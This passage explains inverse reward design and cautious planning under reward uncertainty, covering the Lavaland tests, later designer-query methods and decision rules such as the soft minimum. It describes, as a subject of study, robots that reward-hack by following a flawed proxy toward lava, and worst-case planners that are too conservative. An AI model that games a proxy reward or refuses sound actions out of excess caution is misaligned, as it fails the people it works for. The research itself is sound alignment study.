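The thesis attributes the problem to approximate inference. Hadfield-Menell writes that the symmetries in the posterior would cancel out with a perfect inference algorithm. Perfect inference may fix the mismatch between samples, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the zero point. In the dirt and grass example, the planner's choice changes with the zero point even if the planner knows both hypotheses and their probabilities exactly.

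### Three reference points

The constant cᵢ amounts to a reference point, something against which each hypothesis measures a trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three.

The simplest reference point is the starting state. The planner shifts the features so that this state is worth 0 under every sampled reward function. If the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to. This works better for a robot on a lawn than for a car in motorway traffic, where stopping can be dangerous.

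Another choice for cᵢ is wᵢ · μ(w̃), the value under sample i of the robot's average behaviour in the training environment with the proxy Alice wrote. A robot in doubt then tries to reproduce the feature totals it would have had there, such as the same mixture of dirt and grass. The thesis compares this to a form of imitation learning in which the learner tries to do at least as well as a demonstrator under the least favourable reward.

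They also compared each trajectory with all the others available, using

cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)), summed over every trajectory ξ

With this constant, a trajectory's score is the logarithm of the probability that an approximately optimal robot would follow it if wᵢ were the intended reward. The planner has no fixed behaviour to fall back on, and looks for a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every sample. The largest term again dominates the sum, so cᵢ is usually close to the value of the best trajectory under wᵢ, and the score is roughly the trajectory's own value minus that best value. If there are very many trajectories, their number also raises cᵢ.

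We can apply all three to the Stay, Road and Shortcut problem. We treat the familiar Road as the training behaviour and assume that the planner has drawn all three hypotheses. The middle columns show each action's lowest score.

| Reference point | Stay | Road | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | −1 | −20 | Stay |
| Training behaviour | −4 | 0 | −24 | Road |
| Other trajectories | −10.0 | −6.0 | −24.0 | Road |

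The Road wins in two rows, for different reasons. When trajectories are measured against training behaviour, the Road wins because it is the reference, and another trajectory can beat the reference only by being better under every sampled hypothesis. If the Shortcut were the reference, the Shortcut would win. When trajectories are measured against each other, the Road wins because its largest shortfall is about 6, compared with 10 for Stay and 24 for the Shortcut. This reason has more to do with the problem itself, but it depends on the scale of the rewards under H1. If the rewards under H1 were 4 for the Road and 100 for the Shortcut, the Road's largest shortfall would be 96 and the planner would take the Shortcut.

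*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists three ways to compute a cautious policy: taking the minimum reward per state, taking the minimum reward per trajectory, and comparing with reference features.

### The test maps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated version of Alice's problem in which Rob moves north, south, east or west on a grid. They generated maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells have the same terrain. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass stayed the same.

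The Lavaland test measured the share of runs in which the robot touched at least one lava cell. A robot that ignored lava would touch it fairly often by accident. If lava cells were scattered independently, a ten-cell route would hit at least one about 40% of the time, though clustering changes that figure.

Two versions of the test gave the robot a feature for each terrain. In the side-effects version, lava had its own feature, and no training map contained lava. The reward-hacking version resembled the two-sensor example in the previous section, but each sensor had features for grass and dirt as well as the target. According to the thesis, one sensor reads lava on the test maps as the target, the other reads it as grass, and the proxy uses only the first sensor. A robot that follows the proxy literally will therefore head for lava if the lava is nearer than the real target.

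The researchers picked the proxy weights at random for both versions. Unlike in Alice's story, no designer adjusted the weights until the robot behaved well. The experiments therefore test what the method does with a given proxy, but not whether real designers make the kinds of error it assumes.

The other two versions removed the terrain features. Each cell instead gave the robot 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose average and spread depended on the hidden terrain. The designer had in mind the rewards for target, dirt and grass given in the first section, and forgot that lava might exist. There were two ways to turn those values into a proxy:

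- With raw observations, the researchers took 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells and fitted a linear formula that predicted the intended value from the 50 numbers.
- With classifier features, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gave each label its value.

Rob can be uncertain about lava even without a lava feature, because lava cells produce unusual combinations of the 50 numbers. The average rewards of three terrains put only three constraints on 50 weights. Many sets of weights therefore give dirt, grass and the target the same average rewards but give very different rewards to cells unlike these terrains, and taking the minimum gives those cells a low score. Individual cells vary around the averages, so training behaviour reveals a little more about the weights, but most of them remain uncertain.

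### Choosing a planner and running the test

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the six combinations of two minimums and three reference points, using the side-effects and reward-hacking features. The choice of minimum made the biggest difference, and the per-step version did better. Among the reference points, average training behaviour worked best. The researchers believe this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had taken in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

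The comparison favoured cautious planners. The measure did not include whether the robot reached the target or how long its detour was, so a robot that never left its starting cell would touch no lava and get a perfect result. Since the per-step minimum is the more pessimistic rule, it had an advantage on this measure whether or not the explanation about samples is right. The researchers also chose their planner in the same small world where they then tested it, which probably makes the final results look somewhat better than they should.

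The main experiment compared a robot that follows the proxy literally with robots that use inverse reward design and cautious planning, under each of the two approximations to the posterior. In the versions with terrain features, inverse reward design kept the robot off the lava in the side-effects test and made it less likely to visit the deceptive cells in the reward-hacking test. The results were similar with raw observations, even though the robot had no lava feature and the designer had forgotten about lava.

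The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of three wrong labels, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one of them as the target, which drew the literal robot to it. Inverse reward design also did worse. Its reward hypotheses were linear in the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it was fitted to came from a robot planning with the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The inference therefore had to find linear weights that reproduced the behaviour and also estimate their uncertainty.

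The paper presents these results only as bar charts, whose vertical axes run to 40% for the versions with terrain features and 80% for the others. The published text doesn't state how many maps each bar covers or what the error bars mean, though one conference reviewer asked about the error bars. The direction of the results is clear, but they don't reliably show how much the method helps.

The experiment also can't show how much the posterior and the cautious planner each contribute, because the baseline, the literal robot, has neither. The algebra in the first section gives part of the answer, since a robot that averaged over the posterior would behave as if it were certain of the mean weights. A more informative baseline would be a robot that ignores the proxy's history and avoids any cell unlike those it saw in training. That robot might do just as well in Lavaland. Inverse reward design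 should do better where something is new but can't matter to the designer, or where familiar features appear in a new combination, as they do with the two sensors.

Another reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper recommended accepting it but called the tests "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person. The researchers also saw the planning required for inference as a bottleneck in larger environments. Lavaland is best read as an early demonstration, in a toy world, that the method can work.

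### Lava and the pot of gold

"Inverse Reward Design" also acknowledges a drawback of the method. A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they would be good, such as a giant pot of gold, the paper's example.

Suppose Rob comes across a cell of gold, and the posterior gives gold's weight the same three possible values as lava's: −10, 0 and +10, each with a probability of one third. The lowest value is −10 for both, so the planner avoids both. A bolder aggregation rule could make Rob accept both but couldn't distinguish them, because any rule that uses only these values and probabilities must give lava and gold the same score.

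The Lavaland tests couldn't show this drawback. Lava was the only unfamiliar terrain on the test maps, so avoiding everything unfamiliar was always right. If some of the unfamiliar cells had been gold, a fair measure would have had to count the gold Rob passed up as well as the lava. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* similarly criticises worst-case planning as overly conservative. A robot that treats the world as completely adversarial might refuse to cross a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

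Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to be using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. A single question about the new terrain could distinguish lava from gold, which caution cannot do. Mindermann and colleagues pursued this idea the following year with questions about linear rewards.

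## Later ways to learn the range of possible rewards

Most later versions of inverse reward design collect more evidence from the designer, which narrows the posterior over rewards and leaves a cautious planner less uncertainty to guard against. One version instead widens the posterior when two sources of evidence contradict each other. Engineers working on off-road robots have used recorded driving to learn uncertain rewards for terrain.

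### Menus of rewards

Designers usually try several rewards before settling on one, but the original method uses only the last. Mindermann and colleagues have the robot present a series of short menus of proxy rewards, and the designer picks the proxy from each menu that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. After each choice, the robot updates its posterior with the 2017 likelihood. Z(w) also takes little computation, because it sums over only the proxies on the menu.

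In the plane-ticket example, one menu offers two proxies that both ignore stops. The first leads the robot to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the $7 nonstop flight than either, but she picks the second proxy, and the robot learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. If she could choose any proxy, her choice would never reveal this. With four proxies, a single choice from the full set has four possible outcomes, while repeated choices between pairs can reveal which of the 24 possible rankings is hers.

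The robot picks the menu with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − Σᵢ pᵢ H(answer | wᵢ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even if the robot knew what she wanted, for example because two proxies are equally good and she might pick either.

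Suppose β is 2 and the robot knows that Alice prefers dirt to grass, but gives lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equal probability. It offers her one proxy that leads over five cells of dirt and another that leads across a single cell of lava. She almost certainly picks the dirt proxy if lava is worth −10, picks it 73% of the time if lava is worth 0, and almost never picks it if lava is worth +10. The gain is 0.98 − 0.28 = 0.70 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the weight. On a map without lava, no menu of proxies provides any information about lava's weight. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, in which the robot asks about only one training environment.

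The tests used a simulated designer and two small worlds. In one, a program picks one of 100 flights, each with 20 features. In the other, a robot on a ten-by-ten grid moves towards hot objects and away from cold ones. The measure was regret in new environments, which is how much less of the intended reward the program or robot earned than the best possible behaviour would have. Large menus did better at first because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training. But after about five rounds, small menus led to lower regret than repeated choices from the full set, even when the program assembled them at random. Choosing menus by expected information gain reduced regret further. The simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, which real people are unlikely to do.

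When Mindermann and colleagues had the robot consider only linear rewards, but the intended reward depended on interactions between features, the robot's posterior became narrow while its regret stayed high. A cautious planner using that posterior would find little disagreement among the hypotheses and so take few precautions. Their robot planned with the posterior mean, so it was not risk-averse and relied entirely on questions.

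### Evidence from several environments

Writing one reward that works everywhere is tedious, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, by Ellis Ratner and colleagues, lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment. The robot multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Πᵢ exp(β w · μᵢ(w̃ᵢ)) / Zᵢ(w)

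where μᵢ and Zᵢ are the feature totals and normalising constant for environment i. A hypothesis keeps a high probability only if it explains every proxy, so each new environment tends to narrow the posterior. If one map shows that Alice prefers dirt to grass and another that she prefers grass to gravel, the robot can infer that she prefers dirt to gravel, though neither proxy had to work on both maps.

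Ratner and colleagues tested this on people. Thirty participants recruited online used sliders to set terrain weights in five grid worlds, and 60 used sliders to set weights for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all of them, and it led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

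The grid-world study also separates the benefit of the inference from that of the planner, which the Lavaland test couldn't do. The researchers applied inverse reward design to the single reward written for all five environments and planned with the posterior mean. Regret fell, so the inference helped human designers even without risk-averse planning, although designing a reward separately for each environment still did better.

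The researchers showed participants the target trajectory and asked for a reward that reproduced it. This is easier than the task real designers face, because they also have to work out what they want. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, designing a reward for one map was about as hard as designing one for all the maps together. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

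In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes the environments itself. It again chooses the option with the highest expected information gain, but the options are maps instead of menus. If it had the same doubt about lava, it would ask Alice to write a reward for a map with a route through lava.

Their test used a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane highway. Two other cars and two traffic cones could start in about 274,000 arrangements. With simulated designers, the arrangements the robot proposed reduced regret more than random arrangements or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to where a reward would fail. In one case, the current reward made the car crash on a fairly empty road.

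He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards. The rewards written for the robot's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven rules, including rules against collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Some of the proposals also exposed near misses that broke none of the rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed them. The method replaces much of the robot's caution after deployment with questions during development, but only for situations the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no lava, the robot can't propose a map with lava, and He and Dragan warn that this may lead to unanticipated failures after deployment.

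*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Panagiotis Liampas, bases its questions to the designer on environments the robot meets in use. Once the robot has collected a batch of them, the designer chooses from menus of rewards for each environment. These choices update the posterior, which becomes the starting point for the next batch. The inference can therefore account for lava after Rob has come across it. Until the designer has answered, Rob relies on a cautious planner.

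In 12-by-12 grids with a simulated designer, the robot identified the intended reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the number and size of the batches. Liampas also ran the method of Mindermann and colleagues in a single environment, with the same low-compute way of choosing menus. That method came close to the intended reward after about 50 answers but never fully identified it. When each batch introduced features that the robot had never seen, the batch method needed about 40 answers. In that experiment, while the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had about half the reward variance of an averaging planner's.

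In the experiments without new features, the cautious robot took very safe routes that earned much less reward until the posterior had nearly settled on the intended reward, at which point the loss shrank abruptly. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per menu to cover a whole batch of environments, which would have reduced the designer's work, but the posterior failed to settle. A reward can be the best on the menu in one environment and the worst in another, so a single answer is ambiguous.

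In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that demonstrations in one environment mix information about the reward with the structure of that environment. Their algorithm plans what to teach a learner across several environments and types of feedback. With the same amount of feedback, it led to substantially lower regret in new environments than spreading the teaching uniformly.

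### Sources that contradict each other

Multiplying likelihoods works only if the assumptions behind each one are roughly right. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Learning from her words may assign a high probability to her preferring toast, and learning from her behaviour an equally high probability to her preferring cake. At least one of these conclusions is wrong, and the robot doesn't know which.

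Bayes' rule can produce nonsense in such a case. Suppose the robot thinks that someone who prefers toast would say what Alice said with probability 0.9, someone who prefers cake with probability 0.0001, and someone who prefers pasta with probability 0.05. For her eating habits, the toast and cake probabilities are swapped. If all three preferences were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of pasta is 93%. Neither source of evidence favors pasta, but Alice's words almost rule out cake and her eating habits almost rule out toast.

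Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, multitask inverse reward design, avoids the product. It takes one reward from each source and draws a random number b between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of trajectories, with a share b from a robot following the first reward and the rest from a robot following the second. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it. That reward is one sample from the new posterior, and repeating the procedure with new values of b gives more samples. The new posterior is deliberately wider than either source alone would justify, and covers the behaviour between the two.

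The researchers prove that a robot following any of the sampled rewards gets feature totals that are a weighted average of those it would get by following each of the two original rewards. If the intended reward is linear in the features, the robot's score under it is the same weighted average of the scores from following each original reward, so the robot does at least as well as it would by following the worse one. It can still do badly if both original rewards are bad.

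A variant also allows for errors in individual weights. Suppose one source gives 3 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 0 for cake, 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. If each source has one wrong weight, the intended reward might be 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. The basic method never samples a reward that leads to pasta, because a robot following either source would never make pasta. The variant mixes the weights feature by feature, so it includes this reward.

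A small cooking world shows the difference. Flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and the robot can't undo any step. The planner maximises expected reward but avoids actions that would reduce what it could later achieve under the sampled rewards. With the basic method, the robot makes dough and stops, but with the variant it leaves the flour alone so that pasta remains possible.

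Which is better depends on whether the two sources are right that pasta isn't worth making. Relying on their agreement lets the robot get something done but offers no protection if both are wrong. Stopping at dough also makes sense only if somebody will later say whether to make cake or toast, as the researchers assume. In another test, the robot sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step had given dough a negative reward.

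### Terrain rewards from recorded driving

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, start from demonstrations instead of a written reward. A person drove a simulated robot through a village, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt and avoiding the grass. Mud appeared only in the test areas. Each of the three terrains can have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 hypotheses about the reward, and the method computes the probability of each.

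Ellis and colleagues fix one weight per terrain before the robot sets out, which takes less computation and is easier to trace than checking every plan against several sampled rewards. They measure the uncertainty about each terrain's weight by its entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2, and otherwise it gets its average weight. This discards any link between the weights, such as the one between Alice's two sensors.

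They tried two priors, one uniform and one that favored some terrains over others. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a single set of weights. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on grass | −0.26 | −0.69 | −0.30 |
| Weight on mud | −0.69 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Time in mud, test 1 | 21% | 6% | 31% |
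| Time in mud, test 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Time in mud, test 3 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Path length, test 1 | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| Path length, test 2 | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| Path length, test 3 | 455 | 493 | 465 |

The robot avoided mud completely in two of the three tests, taking a long detour in one of them. It did so because mud's average weight was low, not because of the cautious rule. That rule applies only when entropy exceeds the threshold of 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so both robots used the average weight. The average was low because the permitted weights run from −2 to 1 and have a mean of −0.5. The baseline left mud at its starting value of 0, above grass. A different range could have led a robot that uses the average to favor mud. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have triggered the rule under the uniform prior,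 but grass and mud would then have had the same weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

Listing every hypothesis also becomes impractical as terrains are added, since ten terrains with four possible weights each would give more than a million hypotheses. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) instead train neural networks on expert driving to predict terrain costs and their uncertainty. Changing the vehicle's tolerance for risk changed how it drove near slopes and tall grass.

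Learned terrain costs now work at a much larger scale. The dataset in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) covers about 1,244 square kilometres and includes 1,130 kilometres of recorded vehicle tracks. The paper's planner guided a real Clearpath Warthog, the robot model that Ellis and colleagues simulated, along routes whose lengths were within 5.5% of those of human routes. The system in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) lets a user adjust terrain costs while the robot is in use, by supplying pairs of terrain images and a number for how strongly she prefers one to the other. This reduces the need for cautious planning, provided that the user knows which terrains matter. None of these systems infers what a designer meant by a written reward.

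### Planning for every hypothesis

The main obstacle to using inverse reward design in larger worlds is the amount of planning it requires. To propose one new environment, He and Dragan's robot makes a plan for each of 500 reward hypotheses in each of 64 candidate environments, or 32,000 plans in total. This takes four minutes because their simple car model lets the computer make hundreds of plans at once. If each plan required an hour of reinforcement learning, one proposal would take more than three and a half years on a single machine. He and Dragan call the straightforward way of combining their method with reinforcement learning intractable and leave finding a better way as an open problem.

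They already save time on the normalising constant by reusing the behaviour of the written proxy, whereas the 2017 approximation needs an extra plan for each hypothesis. This shortcut loses some protection. In the earlier example with two sampled proxies that both led over dirt, a lava weight of +10 would have a likelihood of 1/3, the same as the other lava weights, instead of about six in a billion. This loss should shrink as the sample grows to include proxies that lead across lava.

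Krasheninnikov and colleagues also need a lot of computation, because each sample from their posterior takes a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. They suggest using Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights, but leave this to future work.

There is little public record of failed attempts. A comment on *Immobile AI makes a move*, a LessWrong post about extending a learned reward to new situations, mentions at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley that tried to scale up inverse reward design. The comment says it "proved challenging to get working" but gives no details. A reply points out that other Bayesian methods, such as those that learn from demonstrations or comparisons, also provide a distribution over rewards. Researchers who need such a distribution therefore don't have to start from a written proxy.

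Bajgar and colleagues learn the range of possible rewards from demonstrations. Their method first estimates a distribution over the long-run value of each action, then works out which rewards would produce those values. This avoids solving a new planning problem for every reward hypothesis. In their toy grid, the results closely matched those of a slower sampling method.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to run inverse reward design, though some use related ideas for other purposes. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the reward weights that could explain a language model's behaviour. It uses this posterior to audit the model and show how ambiguous its objective is, and does not involve a cautious planner. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) has language models write the components of a reward and uses uncertainty estimates to get good rewards from fewer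 samples. Research on games, driving and language models often approximates the posterior with an ensemble, a group of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty.

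## Worst case, soft minimum and mean minus variance

However a robot arrives at its posterior, it still needs a rule for choosing between Stay, Road and Shortcut. Write Vᵢ for an action's expected reward under hypothesis i, pᵢ for the probability of that hypothesis, and m for the mean, Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ. Three rules are more cautious than the mean:

worst case = minᵢ Vᵢ

soft minimum = −τ log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ/τ)

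mean minus variance = m − λ Σᵢ pᵢ (Vᵢ − m)²

The robot takes the action with the highest score. Someone has to choose the temperature τ and the weight λ, both positive. Although the rules come from different fields, each gives the score an action would get if an adversary altered the probabilities before the robot took the average. The rules differ in which changes the adversary may make and how those changes are penalized.

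### The lowest value over a set of beliefs

Economists arrived at the worst case through a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if it correctly predicts the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen urn. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B explains this, because anyone who thought red was less than 50% likely would have to think black was more than 50% likely.

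Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and value each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that set. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anything from 30% to 70% values either bet on urn B at $30 and either bet on urn A at $50.

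They proved that a person's preferences follow this pattern exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of these are standard, such as the axiom that an action at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall. Two are distinctive:

- Uncertainty aversion: if two actions are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either. In urn B, a toss between red and black wins half the time whatever the mixture.
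- Certainty independence: someone who prefers one action to another still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.

The worst-case rule for rewards is the extreme case in which the set contains every probability distribution over the hypotheses. Averaging is the opposite extreme, in which the set contains only the posterior. Both rules satisfy the axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer the worst case. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) note in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* that the axioms treat the set as part of a person's preferences and don't explain where it comes from.

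The worst-case rule, which picked Stay on the three-action table, scores each action by its worst outcome, so it rates a sure 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10 the same. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, remark that risk theorists rarely use it because it is so conservative. They designed a milder version for randomness in the environment, which takes the worst of a small batch of N outcomes and averages that value over all possible batches.

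The same idea works for reward hypotheses. With N = 2, there is an 81% chance that neither draw is H3, so the Road scores 0.81 × 4 − 0.19 × 1 = 3.05, while the Shortcut scores −0.8. The rule picks the Road for every N from 2 to 15. The 2017 planner also took the lowest value in a sample, but it drew only one sample, so its choice depended partly on chance, which averaging over batches removes.

### Variance as a penalty

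In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone because, under it, no mixed portfolio is better than the best single security. He proposed treating expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. An investor who follows this rule will usually diversify, and will do so sensibly. Sixty railway shares, for example, make a poorly diversified portfolio because railways tend to do badly at the same time.

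The same argument applies to terrain. In the earlier example, the weights of lava and mud are independent, so a route over one cell of each has half the variance of a route over two cells of lava, though both routes have the same mean.

Markowitz didn't prescribe a value of λ. He described how to find the efficient portfolios, those with the least variance for their expected return, and left the investor to choose among them. On the three-action table, the Road has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.25, and the Shortcut a mean of 4 and a variance of 144. The Road beats the Shortcut if

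3.5 − 2.25λ > 4 − 144λ

which holds for λ above about 0.0035. It beats Stay if 3.5 − 2.25λ is positive, which holds for λ below about 1.56. Mean minus variance therefore picks the Road between those two values.

### An adversary who pays to change the probabilities

The soft minimum comes from robust control, the study of decisions that hold up when the decision maker's model is wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues describe adding a "malevolent" second agent, who exposes the weaknesses of a plan by making the model worse.

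Here the adversary replaces the posterior probabilities pᵢ with new ones, qᵢ, chosen to make an action look bad. It pays a price for departing from the posterior, equal to τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy:

D(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. D(q‖p) is the average evidence against p that each observation would provide if q were true, so it measures how easily we could distinguish the two from data. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02, and it would take many tosses to notice the difference. If q lands heads 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.64. It is infinite if q gives any probability to something that p rules out, so the adversary can't introduce a hypothesis that the posterior excludes.

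The action's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

score = min over q of [Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢ + τ D(q‖p)]

Ely Hahami and colleagues solve this problem in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The qᵢ must add up to 1, so at the minimum the derivative with respect to each qᵢ has to equal the same constant:

Vᵢ + τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + τ = constant

Rearranging gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ/τ) / C, where C = Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ/τ)

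The adversary shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which the action does badly, and the shift grows exponentially with the size of the loss. To find the price, take logarithms, which gives log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −Vᵢ/τ − log C, and average over q:

τ D(q‖p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢ − τ log C

Adding the expected reward Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢ cancels the first term on the right. What remains is −τ log C, the soft minimum.

At τ = 10, for example, the adversary raises the combined probability of H2 and H3 from 20% to 83% for the Shortcut. This lowers the expected reward from 4 to −15.0, and adding the penalty of 9.3 for changing the probabilities gives a score of −5.7. For the Road, the adversary raises the probability of H3 only from 10% to 15%, and the score falls from 3.5 to 3.4.

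In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent derive the same formula for a decision maker who has a family of statistical models but distrusts the probabilities assigned to them. They separate this doubt from the fear that every model in the family is wrong. For a robot, the soft minimum over reward hypotheses addresses only doubt about the probabilities. If no hypothesis distinguishes lava from dirt, changing the hypotheses' probabilities won't make the robot avoid lava. Hansen and Sargent also combine the two doubts, with a separate penalty for each. A robot could likewise use one penalty for doubt about the reward and another for doubt about how often its wheels slip.

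The soft minimum's caution comes from the decision to plan against an adversary, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule with the signs reversed, τ log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(Vᵢ/τ), by assuming that the probability of an action being "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward and then averaging over the uncertainty. This rule scores an uncertain action above its mean. At τ = 10 the Shortcut scores 7.9 and the Road 3.6, so the robot takes the Shortcut.

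### From the mean to the lowest value

If τ is large, we can expand the soft minimum as a series:

soft minimum = m − variance/(2τ) + (third central moment)/(6τ²) − …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean and is negative when the large deviations are mostly losses. As τ grows, every term except the mean shrinks to zero, because the growing penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities.

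For small τ, take the lowest value, V_min, out of the sum:

soft minimum = V_min − τ log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−(Vᵢ − V_min)/τ)

As τ approaches 0, the terms for better hypotheses vanish and the sum approaches the probability of the worst one. The logarithm approaches a constant while the τ multiplying it goes to 0, so only V_min remains. In this limit, the adversary can change the probabilities without penalty.

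The soft minimum equals mean minus variance when an action's value V has a Gaussian distribution with mean m. The average of exp(−V/τ) is then exp(−m/τ + variance/(2τ²)), so the soft minimum is m − variance/(2τ), which corresponds to λ = 1/(2τ). With linear rewards, a Gaussian posterior over the weights is enough to make an action's value Gaussian, because the value is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities. The lava posterior, with equal probabilities at −10, 0 and +10, is far from Gaussian.

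The table compares the two rules at matching settings. Stay always scores 0.

| τ | λ = 1/(2τ) | Road, soft minimum | Shortcut, soft minimum | Road, mean minus variance | Shortcut, mean minus variance | Choice under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 3.50 | 3.93 | 3.50 | 3.93 | Shortcut |
| 100 | 0.005 | 3.49 | 3.24 | 3.49 | 3.28 | Road |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.37 | −5.72 | 3.39 | −3.20 | Road |
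| 1 | 0.5 | 1.24 | −18.39 | 2.38 | −68.00 | Road |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.77 | −19.84 | −7.75 | −716.00 | Stay |

The soft minimum picks the Road for τ between about 0.43 and 148. The limits on λ correspond to τ between about 0.32 and 142, so the two rules nearly agree when they are only slightly cautious and differ more as they become more cautious. In both ranges the upper limit is more than 300 times the lower, so with these numbers the choice of the Road doesn't depend on a finely tuned parameter.

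The lower limit on τ comes from a bound on the soft minimum, which can never exceed Vᵢ + τ log(1/pᵢ) for any hypothesis i. For the Road under H3, this bound is −1 + 2.3τ, which is positive only if τ is above 0.43. If H3 were less probable, the bound would be looser and the robot would accept the Road at a lower τ. The worst-case rule doesn't take H3's probability into account.

To help choose τ, Hansen and Sargent suggest trying several values and examining the adversary's probabilities at each. Against the Road, the adversary raises the probability of H3 from 10% to 10.5% at τ = 100 and to 94% at τ = 1. A designer who finds 94% absurd has a reason to use a higher τ. Hahami and colleagues instead set τ equal to a coefficient that language-model training already uses to keep the model close to its starting point. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two play different roles.

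### More reward, lower score

Mean minus variance has a serious defect because it can give a better action a lower score. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 is never worse than a sure 0. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so at λ = 0.3 it scores 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5, and the rule selects the sure 0.

With a prize of x instead of 10, the score is x/2 − 0.3x²/4. It rises until x is about 3.3, falls after that, and is negative for any prize above 6.7. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, give the exact condition for avoiding this, which they take from earlier work by Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues. Raising a reward never lowers the score as long as no value is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. At λ = 0.3 that limit is 1.67, which a prize of 10 exceeds because it is 5 above the mean.

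This can change the robot's choice in the three-action table. At λ = 0.3 the Road scores 2.8, and the robot chooses it. If the Road earned 20 under H1 instead of 4 and nothing else changed, its mean would rise to 16.3 but its variance would rise to 56. Its score would then be −0.5, and the robot would stay where it was even though the Road had become more valuable.

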